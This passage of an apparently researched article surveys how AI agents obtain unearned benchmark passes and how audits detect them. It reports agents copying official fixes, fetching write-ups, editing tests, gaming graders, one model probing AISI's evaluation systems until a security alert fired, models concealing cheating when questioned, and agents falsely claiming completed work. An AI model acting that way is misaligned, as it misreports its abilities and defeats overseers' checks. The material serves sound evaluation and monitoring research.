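Rates on Terminal-Bench were far lower. On 67 tasks that four Claude models all passed, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 each had one violation (1.5%), Fable 5.1 had two (3.0%) and Opus 5 had three (4.5%). A single task changes a model's rate by 1.5 points, so these rates can't be used to rank the models. Among OpenAI's models, GPT-5.5 had violations on 1.3% of tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 12.8% and GPT-6 Astra on none.

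The full results for all 29 groups add up to 3,391 passed tasks, counting each model separately. The judges found violations on 196 of them (5.8%) and other unearned passes on 117 (3.5%). SWE-Bench Pro accounted for 458 of the passed tasks but 138 of the violations, and Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol committed 110 of those 138. The violation rate on the other four benchmarks combined was about 2%.

Agents probably commit more violations on SWE-Bench Pro because they have more opportunity to cheat. Most violations there involved using a reference solution. The official answer to a Terminal-Bench task is harder to copy, so an agent has to find some other weakness to exploit.

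### Why the comparisons are only descriptive

Violations involving reference solutions or other hidden answers fell from 33 for Fable 5 to seven for Fable 5.1 across all the benchmarks, and from 84 for GPT-5.6 Sol to one for GPT-6 Astra. Luo and colleagues call these comparisons descriptive because they used existing runs with whatever settings each group had, including access to the internet and Git history. They don't attribute the drops to better alignment. The newer models may have stopped looking for hidden answers, or someone may have blocked access to the answers before testing the models.

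Opus 4.7 had three attempts at each SWE-Bench Pro task and Fable 5 had one, so Opus 4.7 had more chances for a violation. If all three attempts passed and were independent, a 9% violation rate per attempt would be enough to produce Opus 4.7's 24% per task. The increase from Opus 4.7 to Fable 5 may therefore be larger than it looks.

The Claude and GPT models also ran in different harnesses on different sets of tasks, so the figures of 73% for Fable 5 and 68% for GPT-5.6 Sol don't show which developer's models cheat more. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol both passed all 104 of their tasks. This would be unlikely in a random sample of a hard benchmark, which suggests that the sample favoured tasks with known passes.

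Studies designed to compare models show no consistent trend either. Rogero notes that more capable models generally cheated more in Cursor's audit and on ImpossibleBench, a set of coding tasks that agents can pass only by cheating. On another benchmark, SpecBench, they cheated less.

### Searching many traces together

An auditor who reads one trace at a time can miss a pattern that appears only across several runs. A system called Meerkat, which Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, describe, searches a whole collection together:

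1. It converts each trace into a list of numbers, so that traces with similar content have similar numbers.
2. It groups similar traces into clusters, and similar clusters into larger ones.
3. It gives an agent the traces, the clusters and a plain-language description of what should not happen.
4. The agent chooses which clusters to examine, compares the traces in them, and returns a suspicion score for each trace. It also lists sets of traces that together demonstrate a violation.

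Stein and colleagues tested Meerkat on collections of ImpossibleBench traces in which they knew which traces involved cheating. They measured average precision, which is 1 when every cheating trace ranks above every other trace. In collections of 100 traces, at most five of which involved cheating, Meerkat scored 0.89 using the model Qwen 3.5. The same model scored 0.79 when it judged the traces one at a time. With GPT-5.4-mini, the gap was smaller, with scores of 0.73 for Meerkat and 0.70 for judging traces separately. On a second dataset, judging traces separately worked about as well as Meerkat or slightly better.

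Clustering seems to help only a little when all the evidence of cheating is in one run. It helped much more in finding attackers who had split a harmful request across separate, innocent-looking conversations.

The researchers then used Meerkat on 464 successful Cybench runs from a public collection, covering all 40 tasks and 19 models. In 16 runs (3.4%), on 13 different tasks, the agent had cheated, usually by fetching a public write-up, an official solution or a published flag. Before manual review, 36 traces were considered suspicious. Nine of them were legitimate, and in another 11 the agent tried to cheat, failed, and solved the challenge properly. Without that review, the rate would have been 7.8%.

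Meerkat found 16 cases of cheating, and CAISI had found four. Stein and colleagues therefore describe cheating as about four times more prevalent than previous work had estimated, but the two collections contain different models and different numbers of runs, so the counts don't show that the rate was four times as high.

In the two successful lookups described in detail, the agent first tried to solve the challenge itself. GPT-5.3-Codex spent about 20 turns trying to break a cipher before it searched for a write-up and ran the solution script it found there. GPT-5.4 spent more than 30 turns on another cryptographic challenge, then downloaded the organisers' solution. An auditor who read only the first part of either trace would have missed the lookup.

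A third run, by contrast, failed even though the agent had shown the skill. GPT-5.4 broke out of a restricted Python program, as the task required, but the flag file was missing from its environment. It then submitted the flag from a public write-up, which the check rejected because the benchmark used a different flag.

Meerkat also found grader gaming on BountyBench, where agents write scripts to exploit known vulnerabilities. The check runs each script on the vulnerable code and on a repaired version, and requires it to succeed only on the vulnerable one. One agent that couldn't get the vulnerable program to load wrote a script that searched the source code for the faulty line and reported failure if the line was missing. If the line was there, the script ran a small demonstration that didn't use the vulnerable program. The script therefore met the check's requirement without exploiting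 the vulnerability.

### Agent software that supplied the answers

An unearned pass can also come from the harness. In March 2026, ForgeCode, a harness running Claude Opus 4.6, led the Terminal-Bench 2.0 leaderboard with 81.8%. Before each task, ForgeCode loads a file called AGENTS.md into the model's instructions. The file isn't part of the benchmark, and Stein and colleagues found that it apparently gave the model the answer on two tasks.

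One of these tasks asks which model led a particular Scandinavian language leaderboard in August 2025. In all four passing runs, the agent did some research, but it didn't support the answer the agent eventually gave. The agent then read the file and learned that an earlier run had failed because it gave a different name from the expected one, which the file included. It copied the expected name and "verified" it against the same file.

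The other task is to work out from data which of several variables influence one another. In all five passing runs, the agent wrote down the six correct links without analysing the data. The file's text doesn't appear in these traces, but the agent said it was using the correct links "from guidelines". A lucky guess or a memory from training might explain one such run, but five identical runs are much harder to explain that way, which is a good reason to compare traces.

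Stein and colleagues call this developer cheating. The file reads like notes saved from an earlier scored run, so an automatic process may have written it without anyone deliberately planting the answers. The passes are unearned either way, and the model only followed the instructions its harness supplied.

The effect on ForgeCode's score is uncertain but is likely to be between 2 and 10 percentage points. The nine confirmed passes account for about 2 points. But 110 of ForgeCode's 364 passing traces mention the file or "project guidelines". If those runs had done only as well as the next-best harness with the same model, the score would have been 71.7%, and ForgeCode would have dropped from first place to fourteenth. That estimate is probably too severe, since much of the guidance seems to have been ordinary advice about installing software.

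The researchers also audited 900 passing traces from six other harnesses and found only one attempt to cheat, which failed. (The choice of judge mattered here. Meerkat found both of ForgeCode's leaked answers when it used Claude Opus 4.6, one with GPT-5.4, and neither with GPT-5.4-mini.)

An audit can also catch the evaluators' own mistakes. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) carried out 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks for about $40,000. They used a language model to help inspect the logs from four of the benchmarks. One tau-bench harness turned out to have a data leak, so they had to discard its results after spending a significant amount on the runs.

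Some agents in the logs also looked up a benchmark's answers on Hugging Face. Others used the wrong credit card to book flights, which would be a serious failure with a real customer. On AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, agents were instructed not to guess. Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes found the right answer but withheld it because it wasn't sure, so its score understated what it could do.

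### Whether the agent needed what it found

A trace can show that an agent saw the answer without showing that the agent needed it. Cursor tested whether agents needed it by blocking access and rerunning the tasks. Luo and Peng planted correct or wrong answers in otherwise identical sources, and also ran each question with no planted answer as a baseline. Planting the correct answer raised success rates by 11.3 to 18.0 percentage points over that baseline. They attribute an individual pass to the planted source if the model failed without it, passed with it, and had seen it before answering.

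This method needs control over what the agent reads, so it can't be applied to traces that already exist. Luo and Peng therefore tried a simple detector that looks for a single source covering both the question and the answer. For each source $s$ that the agent saw, let $r_q(s)$ be the share of the question's words that appear in it, and $r_a(s)$ the share of the words in the agent's answer. The detector's score is

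$$\max_s \; r_q(s)\,r_a(s)$$

A source with 80% of the question's words and all of the answer's gives a score of 0.8. The score drops to 0.1 if one source has 80% of the question's words and none of the answer's, while another has the whole answer but only 10% of the question's words. An agent that read both sources would still know just as much.

Luo and Peng measured how often the detector gives a higher score to a pass that depended on the planted source than to an honest one. It did so 93% to 97% of the time when one source contained the whole answer. When they split the information across two sources, the rate fell to 38% with one model and 14% with another, both worse than chance. The split test covered only 36 questions, so its figures are rough. The split information still raised success rates by 11.8 and 14.6 points compared with wrong information.

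Leaked answers can also hide differences between models. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model beat the 14-billion-parameter version by 5.0 points without the planted sentence, but the two were effectively tied when it was included, with the larger model 0.6 points behind.

The "Lucky Pass" label from AgentLens describes how orderly the agent's work was, not where the answer came from.

### Comparing published rates

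METR's 2025 figures for OpenAI's o3, cited by Luo and colleagues, fall at both ends of the range. The model gamed the evaluation in 30.4% of runs on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, but in 0.7% of runs on HCAST, a broader set of software tasks. One possible reason is that agents could see the scoring function on RE-Bench, so they knew what to aim for.

In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR reviewed apparently successful runs on tasks that take people more than eight hours and found that the agent had hacked the evaluation or otherwise cheated in at least 16% of them. The figure is a lower bound because auditors may have missed some cases. Others often omit this qualification when they repeat the figure. For example, secureainow's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving* gives it as simply 16%.

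The table puts these figures beside the others, in order of size.

| Source | Benchmark | What counts | Share of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Cybench | passing with a flag or write-up found online | all runs | 0.3% |
| METR, cited by Luo and colleagues | HCAST, o3 | gaming the evaluation | all runs | 0.7% |
| Luo and colleagues | four benchmarks other than SWE-Bench Pro | confirmed violation | passed tasks | 2% |
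| Stein and colleagues | Cybench | passing by cheating, mostly with published solutions | passes | 3.4% |
| Sahoo and colleagues | SWE-bench Verified | disorderly route to a working patch | passes | 10.7% |
| METR | tasks over eight hours | cheating | apparent successes | at least 16% |
| Milner and colleagues | four flag benchmarks | flag without a supported solution | recovered flags | 16.2% |
| METR, cited by Luo and colleagues | RE-Bench, o3 | gaming the evaluation | all runs | 30.4% |
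| Jain | SWE-Bench Pro, Opus 4.8 | retrieving the known fix | passes | 63% |
| Luo and colleagues | SWE-Bench Pro, Fable 5 | confirmed violation | passed tasks | 73% |
| METR, cited by Rogero | early MirrorCode, Opus 4.6 | attempted cheating | attempts | about 80% |

The rates differ partly because they use different denominators. Dividing a share of all runs by the pass rate gives a share of passes, as long as the count includes only successful cheating. If the agents in CAISI's logs passed 20% of their Cybench runs, CAISI's 0.3% of runs would be 1.5% of passes, much closer to the 3.4% from Meerkat. A rate per task can be higher still if one bad attempt out of several is enough to mark the whole task.

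Audits that count attempts to cheat, and not only successes, can report a much higher rate. The 80% at the bottom of the table is how often Opus 4.6 tried to cheat on MirrorCode, where agents have to recreate a program without seeing its source code. Many of those attempts may have gained it nothing. In another case that Rogero cites, Anthropic found 18 runs in which the same model tried to recover the answer key to BrowseComp, a web research benchmark, but it succeeded in only two of them.

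Definitions also differ. On Cybench alone, Milner and colleagues' rate of 31.0% is nine times Meerkat's, mainly because they also counted exposed flags.

The largest gaps appear even when the same auditors apply the same definition to the same model. Fable 5 had violations on 73% of its matched SWE-Bench Pro tasks and 1.5% of its matched Terminal-Bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol's rates were 68% and 13%, and o3's rate on RE-Bench was more than 40 times its rate on HCAST. The rate seems to depend most on what the agent could reach or see during the task. The model matters too, since the rates for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol differed by a factor of ten on the same Terminal-Bench tasks, though unequal settings may explain some of that difference.

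## How far an audit can be trusted and how it corrects a score

A published rate of unearned passes depends on the auditor's mistakes as well as the agent's behaviour, because an auditor can miss a shortcut or flag a legitimate pass. Success checks also fail some runs that solved the task, so subtracting the flagged passes from a score doesn't give the true solve rate.

### Attempts to cheat in AISI's hacking tests

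In July 2026, AISI reported how often five models tried to cheat in its flag-capture tests by going outside a task's scope or rules. No prompt told the models to cheat. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* puts the sample at 475 runs per model, and The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives these rates:

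| Model | Runs with an attempt to cheat |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 14.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 11.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 9.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7.8% |

Chance alone could move each rate by two or three percentage points, so the ranking of models with similar rates means little. AISI found no clear link between capability and attempts to cheat, and thinks the details of a model's training matter more.

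The models often searched the web for solutions or attacked machines that weren't the target. Some probed the evaluation software to see if it would leak the answer. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a task impossible, and the model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert.

The monitor, a judge model, read each trace and labelled both the whole run and individual actions. AISI revised it several times to reduce false alarms, then ran it on cheating examples that people had found by hand to estimate how many it missed.

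AISI calls its percentages lower bounds because the monitor may have missed some attempts. They probably are lower bounds, though this assumes that any remaining false alarms are rarer than the misses. The test for misses may have been too easy, since examples found by hand are likely to be conspicuous. The percentages count attempts whether or not the model got a flag, so they are not false-credit rates.

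AISI also tried two simpler ways to detect cheating. One was to ask the model afterwards whether it had done anything prohibited or suspicious. Models didn't reliably mention their attempts to cheat, and described them as wrong less than half the time. Some admitted the action but called it allowed, which may have been a misunderstanding.

The other method was to read the model's written reasoning. According to The Decoder, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of its cheating cases, because the model controls when it reasons in writing. GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of the unauthorised action in 40% of cases. Sometimes a model's reasoning included the question of whether an action would be cheating, and the model took the action anyway.

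AISI relies on people to review the traces behind its published capability results. As far as it knows, no model has cheated successfully in those results without being caught. This claim is plausible for flag tasks, where a reviewer can check where the flag first appeared. But reviewers can't count the cases they missed. AISI could test them by adding known cheating runs to the traces and counting how many they find. It expects its current methods to become less effective as models improve.

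### How often judge models are right

Recall is the share of unearned passes that a judge flags. Precision is the share of its flags that are correct. Suppose a judge catches 80% of unearned passes and wrongly flags 5% of earned ones. Its results on two sets of 1,000 passes would look like this:

| | 100 unearned passes | 20 unearned passes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 45 | 49 |
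| Recall | 80% | 80% |
| Precision | 64% | 25% |

A judge's precision drops when unearned passes are rare, even if it is just as good at telling them from earned ones. A precision figure from a sample with a lot of cheating will therefore be too high for ordinary traces. The auditor can raise precision by accepting only high-confidence findings, but this usually lowers recall. CAISI, for example, set a cut-off of 5 out of 10.

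Recall also depends on the kind of cheating in the test. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) built a detector that checks whether an agent computed its answer or just wrote it down. They planted the correct answer in runs the detector had cleared. It flagged 36 of 38 runs where the answer had no visible source, but only 2 of 45 where code the agent had run wrote out the answer. The detector would usually miss an agent that put a made-up answer inside a short script.

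*Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) set a harder test by inserting cheating commands into 169 real traces and asking models to identify those exact commands. The best model, Claude Opus 5, averaged an F1 score of 65 out of 100. GPT-5.6 Sol found 69% of the inserted commands, but only 55% of its flags were correct.

The worst result comes from *BenchShield* (2026), where a judge saw only the task, the trace and the official outcome. It missed 65% of the cheating runs and wrongly flagged 62.5% of the clean ones. *BenchShield* concludes that the trace alone doesn't contain enough information. That may be part of the problem, but random guessing would have missed only about half of the cheating runs and flagged about half of the clean ones, so the judge was probably relying on misleading cues.

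Failure itself may mislead an auditor, since a run that goes badly can look suspicious. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) therefore counts false alarms on honest failures separately. It found that a more capable monitor distinguished cheating from honest failure better than an 8-billion-parameter model given the same inputs.

CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* recommends designing and validating a review tool in repeated rounds, a process that CAISI and AISI helped set out in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026). Each round fits the tool more closely to examples the developers have already seen, so the final test needs a fresh set of traces.

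### Why 87% agreement can give a kappa of 0.25

Precision and recall require correct labels, which usually come from people, and people disagree. To check Scale AI's audit, two authors independently labelled 39 traces. Luo and colleagues report that they agreed on 34 (87.2%) about whether the pass was legitimate or unearned. But Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance, was only 0.25. Its formula is

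$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

where $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected if each person had used the labels equally often but at random. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

The published figures fit only one set of counts:

| | Lenient author: unearned | Lenient author: legitimate |
|---|---|---|
| Harsh author: unearned | 33 | 5 |
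| Harsh author: legitimate | 0 | 1 |

(One author was the harsher in every disagreement, which accounts for the zero. Swapping the 33 and the 1 would give the same kappa, but the authors also disagreed about which unearned passes were violations in three cases, so they must have agreed on more than one unearned pass.)

The harsh author called 38 of the 39 passes unearned, and the lenient author called 33 unearned. Two people who used the label that often would agree on most traces by accident:

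$$P_e = \frac{38}{39}\cdot\frac{33}{39} + \frac{1}{39}\cdot\frac{6}{39} \approx 0.828$$

Kappa is then $(0.872-0.828)/(1-0.828) \approx 0.25$. If the 34 agreements had been split evenly between the two labels, kappa would have been 0.75 with the same five disagreements. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* likewise shows that 88% agreement can give a kappa of 0.18 or 0.77, depending on how common each rating is.

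Luo and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.74 after adjusting for rare labels. Sediqin and colleagues make the same adjustment for a sample where two people agreed on 36 of 40 labels, which raises kappa from 0.29 to 0.80. The adjusted kappa is a reasonable summary of overall agreement, but it can hide a gap in the evidence. In Luo and colleagues' sample, six passes were called legitimate by at least one annotator, and the annotators agreed on only one of the six. The sample therefore gives almost no evidence that people can agree on what makes a pass legitimate.

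The sample is also a weak test of false alarms. The judges matched the human labels on all 31 traces where both authors agreed on one of the three labels, but only one of those traces was legitimate. The sample can't be representative, because nearly all of its passes are unearned, while the judges found only about 9% of passed tasks unearned in the full audit. A better check would include many passes that the judges had called legitimate, since any unearned passes they missed would be among those. The reviewers of CTF-ABACUS tested both kinds of verdict.

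Agreement between judge models is even weaker evidence, because the judges can make the same mistake. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. People then labelled a small set of cases. The two judges had agreed on 23 of these, but were wrong on five of the 23. Most of the cases were deliberately difficult, so this isn't an estimate of the judges' normal error rate.

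### Judges that believe the agent

A judge model may also accept the agent's own account of what it did. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied runs where the agent said it had finished but the database showed otherwise. In a typical case, an airline agent tells a customer about a refund it never issued. Of 1,730 failed runs on tau2-bench, 616 ended this way.

Advani tested five judge models with five kinds of prompt, including one that removed the agent's closing message and one that gave the judge a checklist. A separate test supplied the full task specification. Advani measured AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more suspicious than a real one. Random guessing scores 0.5, and no judge scored above 0.65. Confident wording such as "successfully" made the judges rate a run as more complete, whether or not it was.

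On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated personal apps, the judges saw only a list of the agent's actions. Their best score was 0.54, in a slightly different comparison between false successes and failures the agent admitted. With no confident language to go by, the judges tended to treat a long series of actions as a sign of success.

Simple classifiers did much better, scoring 0.83 on tau2-bench and 0.95 on AppWorld. They counted words or types of action and learned from labelled runs which ones were associated with false success. But they need labelled examples from the same benchmark, and an agent trained to avoid the patterns they rely on might escape detection.

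The judges in this study included GPT-4o and o3-mini, so newer ones may do better. The success checks had already caught all of these failures. Auditing passes is a different job, but an auditor can get it wrong just as easily by trusting what the agent wrote. This is one reason to give a judge the database records, test results or grading code along with the trace.

### Failures that should have been passes

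An audit of passes alone can only lower a score, but audits of failures and of the tasks themselves show that success checks also reject a lot of good work.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro. An automated filter flagged 286 of them as possibly broken. Coding agents then investigated each flagged task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The researcher judged 200 tasks broken (27.4% of all 731) and the engineers judged 249 broken (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had cleared.

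OpenAI had recommended SWE-Bench Pro after an earlier audit found design flaws and leaked answers in SWE-bench Verified. It has now withdrawn the recommendation.

Most of the faults in SWE-Bench Pro make the agent more likely to fail. The tests may require implementation details that the prompt doesn't mention, or the prompt may omit a requirement or mislead the agent. Tests that accept incomplete work were the main fault in only 4.1% of tasks according to the first review, and 9.4% according to the engineers. That leaves about a quarter of the benchmark with a fault that mainly causes good solutions to fail.

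If those tasks were all impossible, no agent could score much above 76%. But OpenAI reports a top score of 80.3%, and Cursor measured 87.1% for Claude Opus 4.8 with open access. So agents pass some tasks whose tests require things the prompt doesn't mention. They may have worked out the missing detail from the surrounding code, or seen the hidden tests or the official fix. An auditor could usefully start with the passes on broken tasks.

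Dong and colleagues audited 150 failed runs from five benchmarks in which agents operate websites or desktop software. Two judge models labelled every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including every run on which the judges disagreed. In 16 runs (10.7%), the agent had done the task but the check rejected it. Another seven (4.7%) failed because the task was broken. One OSWorld task, for example, asked for the battery percentage of a virtual machine that had no battery. Together, these make up 15.3% of the failed runs (95% interval 10% to 22%).

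The audit found that WebArena's check had wrongly rejected the answer in 5 of 23 failures. On AssistantBench, it found 5 broken tasks among 23, caused by problems such as dead search engines. It found no wrong verdicts among 24 failures on WorkArena, which checks records in business software. Without screenshots, one judge found 8 wrongful rejections instead of 14, and the other found 6 instead of 10.

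A run can also fail without testing the agent's ability. In an earlier review of 6,390 hacking traces, AISI found that one model had refused the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It often submitted an apology through the tool meant for flags. The success check correctly recorded that the model had found no flag, but those failures don't show that it was unable to find one.

### Correcting a score

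The observed pass rate $P$ depends on the true solve rate $p$, the false-credit rate $f$ and the wrongful-rejection rate $m$. Solving the earlier equation for $p$ gives

$$p = \frac{P-f}{1-m-f}$$

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to correct scores from judge models. Rogan and Gladen derived it in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from the results of an imperfect test.

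It is easy to put the wrong numbers into the formula. The unearned share of passes is not $f$. The value of $m$ is a share of solved runs, so Dong and colleagues' 10.7%, which is a share of failures, can't be used for it.

To get $f$ and $m$, an auditor can read a random sample of passes and a random sample of failures, then scale up the results. Suppose an agent passes 600 of 1,000 runs, and the auditor reads 100 passes and 100 failures:

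| | Passes | Failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All runs | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Runs audited | 100 | 100 | 200 |
| Wrong verdicts found | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated solved runs | 480 | 40 | 520 |
| Estimated unsolved runs | 120 | 360 | 480 |

The check credited 120 of the 480 unsolved runs, so $f = 0.25$. It rejected 40 of the 520 solved runs, so $m \approx 0.077$. The corrected solve rate is

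$$p = \frac{0.60-0.25}{1-0.077-0.25} \approx 0.52$$

The table already gives this answer, 520 solved runs out of 1,000. The formula is useful for applying the same error rates to runs that nobody has audited. Using the audit's raw shares, 0.20 and 0.10, in the formula would have given 0.57 instead of 0.52.

With these error rates, the check overstates any true solve rate below about 76% and understates any rate above it. An agent that solved 90% of runs would score about 86%.

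The corrected score needs an interval that reflects the small size of the audit. Let $u$ be the share of audited passes that are unearned, $v$ the share of audited failures that are wrong, $n_1$ and $n_0$ the two sample sizes, and $N$ the total number of runs. If the runs are independent, the variance of the estimate is approximately

$$\frac{P^2u(1-u)}{n_1} + \frac{(1-P)^2v(1-v)}{n_0} + \frac{(1-u-v)^2P(1-P)}{N}$$

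In the example, this gives a standard error of 2.9 percentage points and a 95% interval of 46% to 58%. An evaluator who ignored the check's errors would have reported 60%, with an interval of 57% to 63%. About 86% of the variance comes from the first two terms, so auditing more traces would reduce it far more than running the agent again.

The best split between passes and failures depends on the error rates. Lee and colleagues suggest first labelling about ten cases of each kind as a pilot, then using the results to decide how to divide the rest. In the example, the best split would be two passes for every failure, though this would narrow the interval only slightly.

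An audit that finds no unearned passes still leaves some uncertainty. If 50 randomly chosen passes are all legitimate, the 95% interval for the share of passes that are unearned runs from zero to about 7%. With 100 passes, the upper limit is just under 4%.

Runs on the same task often share the same fault, which makes the formula's interval too narrow. One remedy is to resample whole tasks at random thousands of times and measure how much the recalculated score varies. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) resamples scientific papers instead of tasks, and also redraws the judge's error rates each time.

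The correction becomes unstable when the check is poor, because the denominator $1-m-f$ shrinks as $f$ and $m$ rise, and small errors in the estimated rates change the result more. If the observed pass rate is lower than the estimate of $f$, the formula gives a negative solve rate, which the evaluator has to treat as zero.

Using one agent's error rates to correct another's score is even riskier. In the robot study, the check credited 35% of failed runs by the strongest policy but only 8% of those by π0.5. Applying the 35% rate to π0.5's original score of 46.2% would give a solve rate of 17%, whereas the repaired check gave 42.3%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) describes a case where borrowed error rates reversed a comparison between two language models, favouring the worse one. The confidence interval wrongly suggested that this result was reliable.

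All of these methods assume the auditor's labels are correct. In Dong and colleagues' audit, four reviewers (two judge models and two groups of people) labelled the same 104 runs, and their estimates of the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. In the worked example, an auditor who found 5% of failures to be wrongful would get a solve rate of 50%, and one who found 20% would get 56%. The interval doesn't include error in the auditor's labels, so an evaluator should also show how the result changes with a different auditor.

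### Failing, dropping or rerunning an unearned pass

The corrected 52% treats every unearned pass as an unsolved run. An evaluator could also drop those runs from the score or repeat them with the shortcut closed. The choice can matter more than any sampling error, as these scores on SWE-Bench Pro show:

| Treatment of unearned passes | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as passes | 87% | 74% |
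| Counted as failures | 32% | 19% |
| Dropped | 71% | 42% |
| Rerun with restricted access | 73% | not available |

The figures for Opus 4.8 follow from Cursor's audit, and those for Fable 5 from Luo and colleagues' violation counts on 70 tasks.

Counting unearned passes as failures gives the right score for what the agent demonstrated in those runs. Using that score to estimate what the agent can do assumes that it would have failed every one of those tasks without the shortcut, which was badly wrong for Opus 4.8.

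Dropping the runs in which an agent cheated assumes that it would have done as well on those tasks as on the rest. For Opus 4.8, the resulting score is within two points of the rerun, but that may have been luck. The agents in Stein and colleagues' Cybench examples looked for a write-up only after failing to solve the challenge themselves. If agents mostly cheat when they are stuck, dropping those runs removes the hardest tasks and makes the score too high. Dropping runs also leaves each model with a different set of tasks, so their scores may no longer be comparable.

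Dropping runs is easier to justify when the task was impossible, as in the hacking challenges with unreachable targets. It is best to drop a broken task for every model, so that all models are still scored on the same tasks.

A rerun with the shortcut closed measures whether agents can pass without it, whereas the other two methods assume an answer. Results vary by task. When Luo and colleagues closed the shortcut on a SWE-Bench Pro task, agents still solved it legitimately. On an Agents' Last Exam task, three models had copied a published description of a robot. After the researchers blocked network access, the models passed one of nine new attempts in total.

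A rerun with restrictions, like Cursor's, gives an accurate score only if the restrictions block all access to the answer without removing legitimate help. The evaluator should therefore audit the new passes too.

Rerunning only the suspicious passes makes a score too low, even if the agent never cheated. Some passes are lucky runs on tasks the agent usually fails, so a rerun will probably turn them into failures, but unlucky failures are not rerun and still count as failures. Sediqin and colleagues repeated 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam five times with each of five agents. Where an agent had a recorded pass but its repeats gave mixed results, the repeats averaged 0.12 to 0.31 points lower than the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cursor avoided this problem by rerunning the whole benchmark. Another option, which takes fewer runs, is to also rerun random samples of earned passes and failures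 under the same restrictions and see how much their results change.

Reruns take time that evaluators may not have before a model's release. AISI warns that this time pressure could prevent the checks needed for high confidence. It cites METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol as one that cheating significantly affected.

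## Designing checks that are harder to pass without the capability

Audits and reruns deal with unearned passes after they happen. Benchmark designers can also prevent some unearned passes by changing the check, the task environment or the instructions. Most of these changes make the task less like real work, and some make honest agents fail.

### Baselines, harder guesses and fresh flags

The easiest precaution is to run agents with no capability before testing real ones. A null agent shows how much credit the check gives for doing nothing (38% on tau-bench's airline tasks), and a random guesser shows how much it gives for luck. The tasks stay the same, so they remain as realistic as before. If the baseline is high, the designer can publish it next to the scores or require more evidence of work. For example, the agent might have to name the fare rule that forbids a refund as well as leave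 the booking unchanged.

To prevent guessing and listing, Zhu and colleagues recommend answers that are too complex to guess. But many real questions, such as whether a ticket is refundable, have short answers, and a benchmark without them would be less realistic. A designer can keep such questions by grading several together and giving credit only if all the answers are right. An agent that guesses on ten independent yes-or-no questions has about one chance in a thousand of passing, but an agent that gets nine right also receives no credit.

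In hacking exercises, the target can generate a new flag for each run, as in ExploitGym, so a flag that the agent remembers or finds in a write-up won't pass. The agent can still get the new flag by following a published solution or reading an exposed file. Flags read from exposed files were the most common kind of unsupported flag in Milner and colleagues' study. ExploitGym guards against exposure by storing the flag where the agent can read it only by running code with privileges it shouldn't have.

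Using fresh flags doesn't make an exercise less realistic, because flags are artificial anyway. But it takes extra work when the flag is inside a file that comes with the challenge, such as an encrypted message.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Judging whether a repaired check works is hard without knowing which passes are unearned. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) avoids this problem by using coding tasks in which every pass is unearned. It alters the tests for tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of short programming problems, so that they contradict the instructions. The "one-off" version of a task changes one expected value, for example by requiring 3 where the right answer is 2. The "conflicting" version adds an assertion that contradicts an existing one.

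The agent's instructions say to follow the written description, leave the tests alone, and stop and report any test that is wrong, so an honest agent fails. The true solve rate $p$ is therefore zero, and the observed pass rate $P$ equals the false-credit rate $f$.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly passed by editing the tests. OpenAI's models used a wider range of methods, including code that recognised a particular test and returned its expected value.

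These rates don't carry over to ordinary tasks, where an agent can often pass by solving the problem and so has less reason to cheat. ImpossibleBench also lets agents read and edit the tests, whereas SWE-bench hides them and restores its test files before scoring. ImpossibleBench covers only one kind of cheating. Copying the official fix, the most common violation on SWE-Bench Pro, doesn't help on ImpossibleBench because that fix fails the altered tests. An agent that copies answers whenever it can might therefore look honest there.

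A pass isn't always a sign of dishonesty, either. In one task, the agent's instructions are to stop Django, a web framework, from using the outdated name of a database setting, but the altered test requires the old name. Claude Opus 4.1 first wrote correct code. When the test failed, it reversed the change and said this was for backward compatibility. The result contradicts the instructions, so the pass is unearned, but a programmer might have done the same in good faith.

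Some of the tasks are also faulty. A language model wrote the altered tests, and for SWE-bench the researchers removed those that the official fix or an empty patch could pass. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), which used the benchmark to study the effects of training, still dropped 54 of 348 one-off and 66 of 348 conflicting SWE-bench tasks because the altered test files were broken, including some that didn't compile. An agent can't normally pass a test file that doesn't run, so these tasks probably make cheating look rarer than it is.

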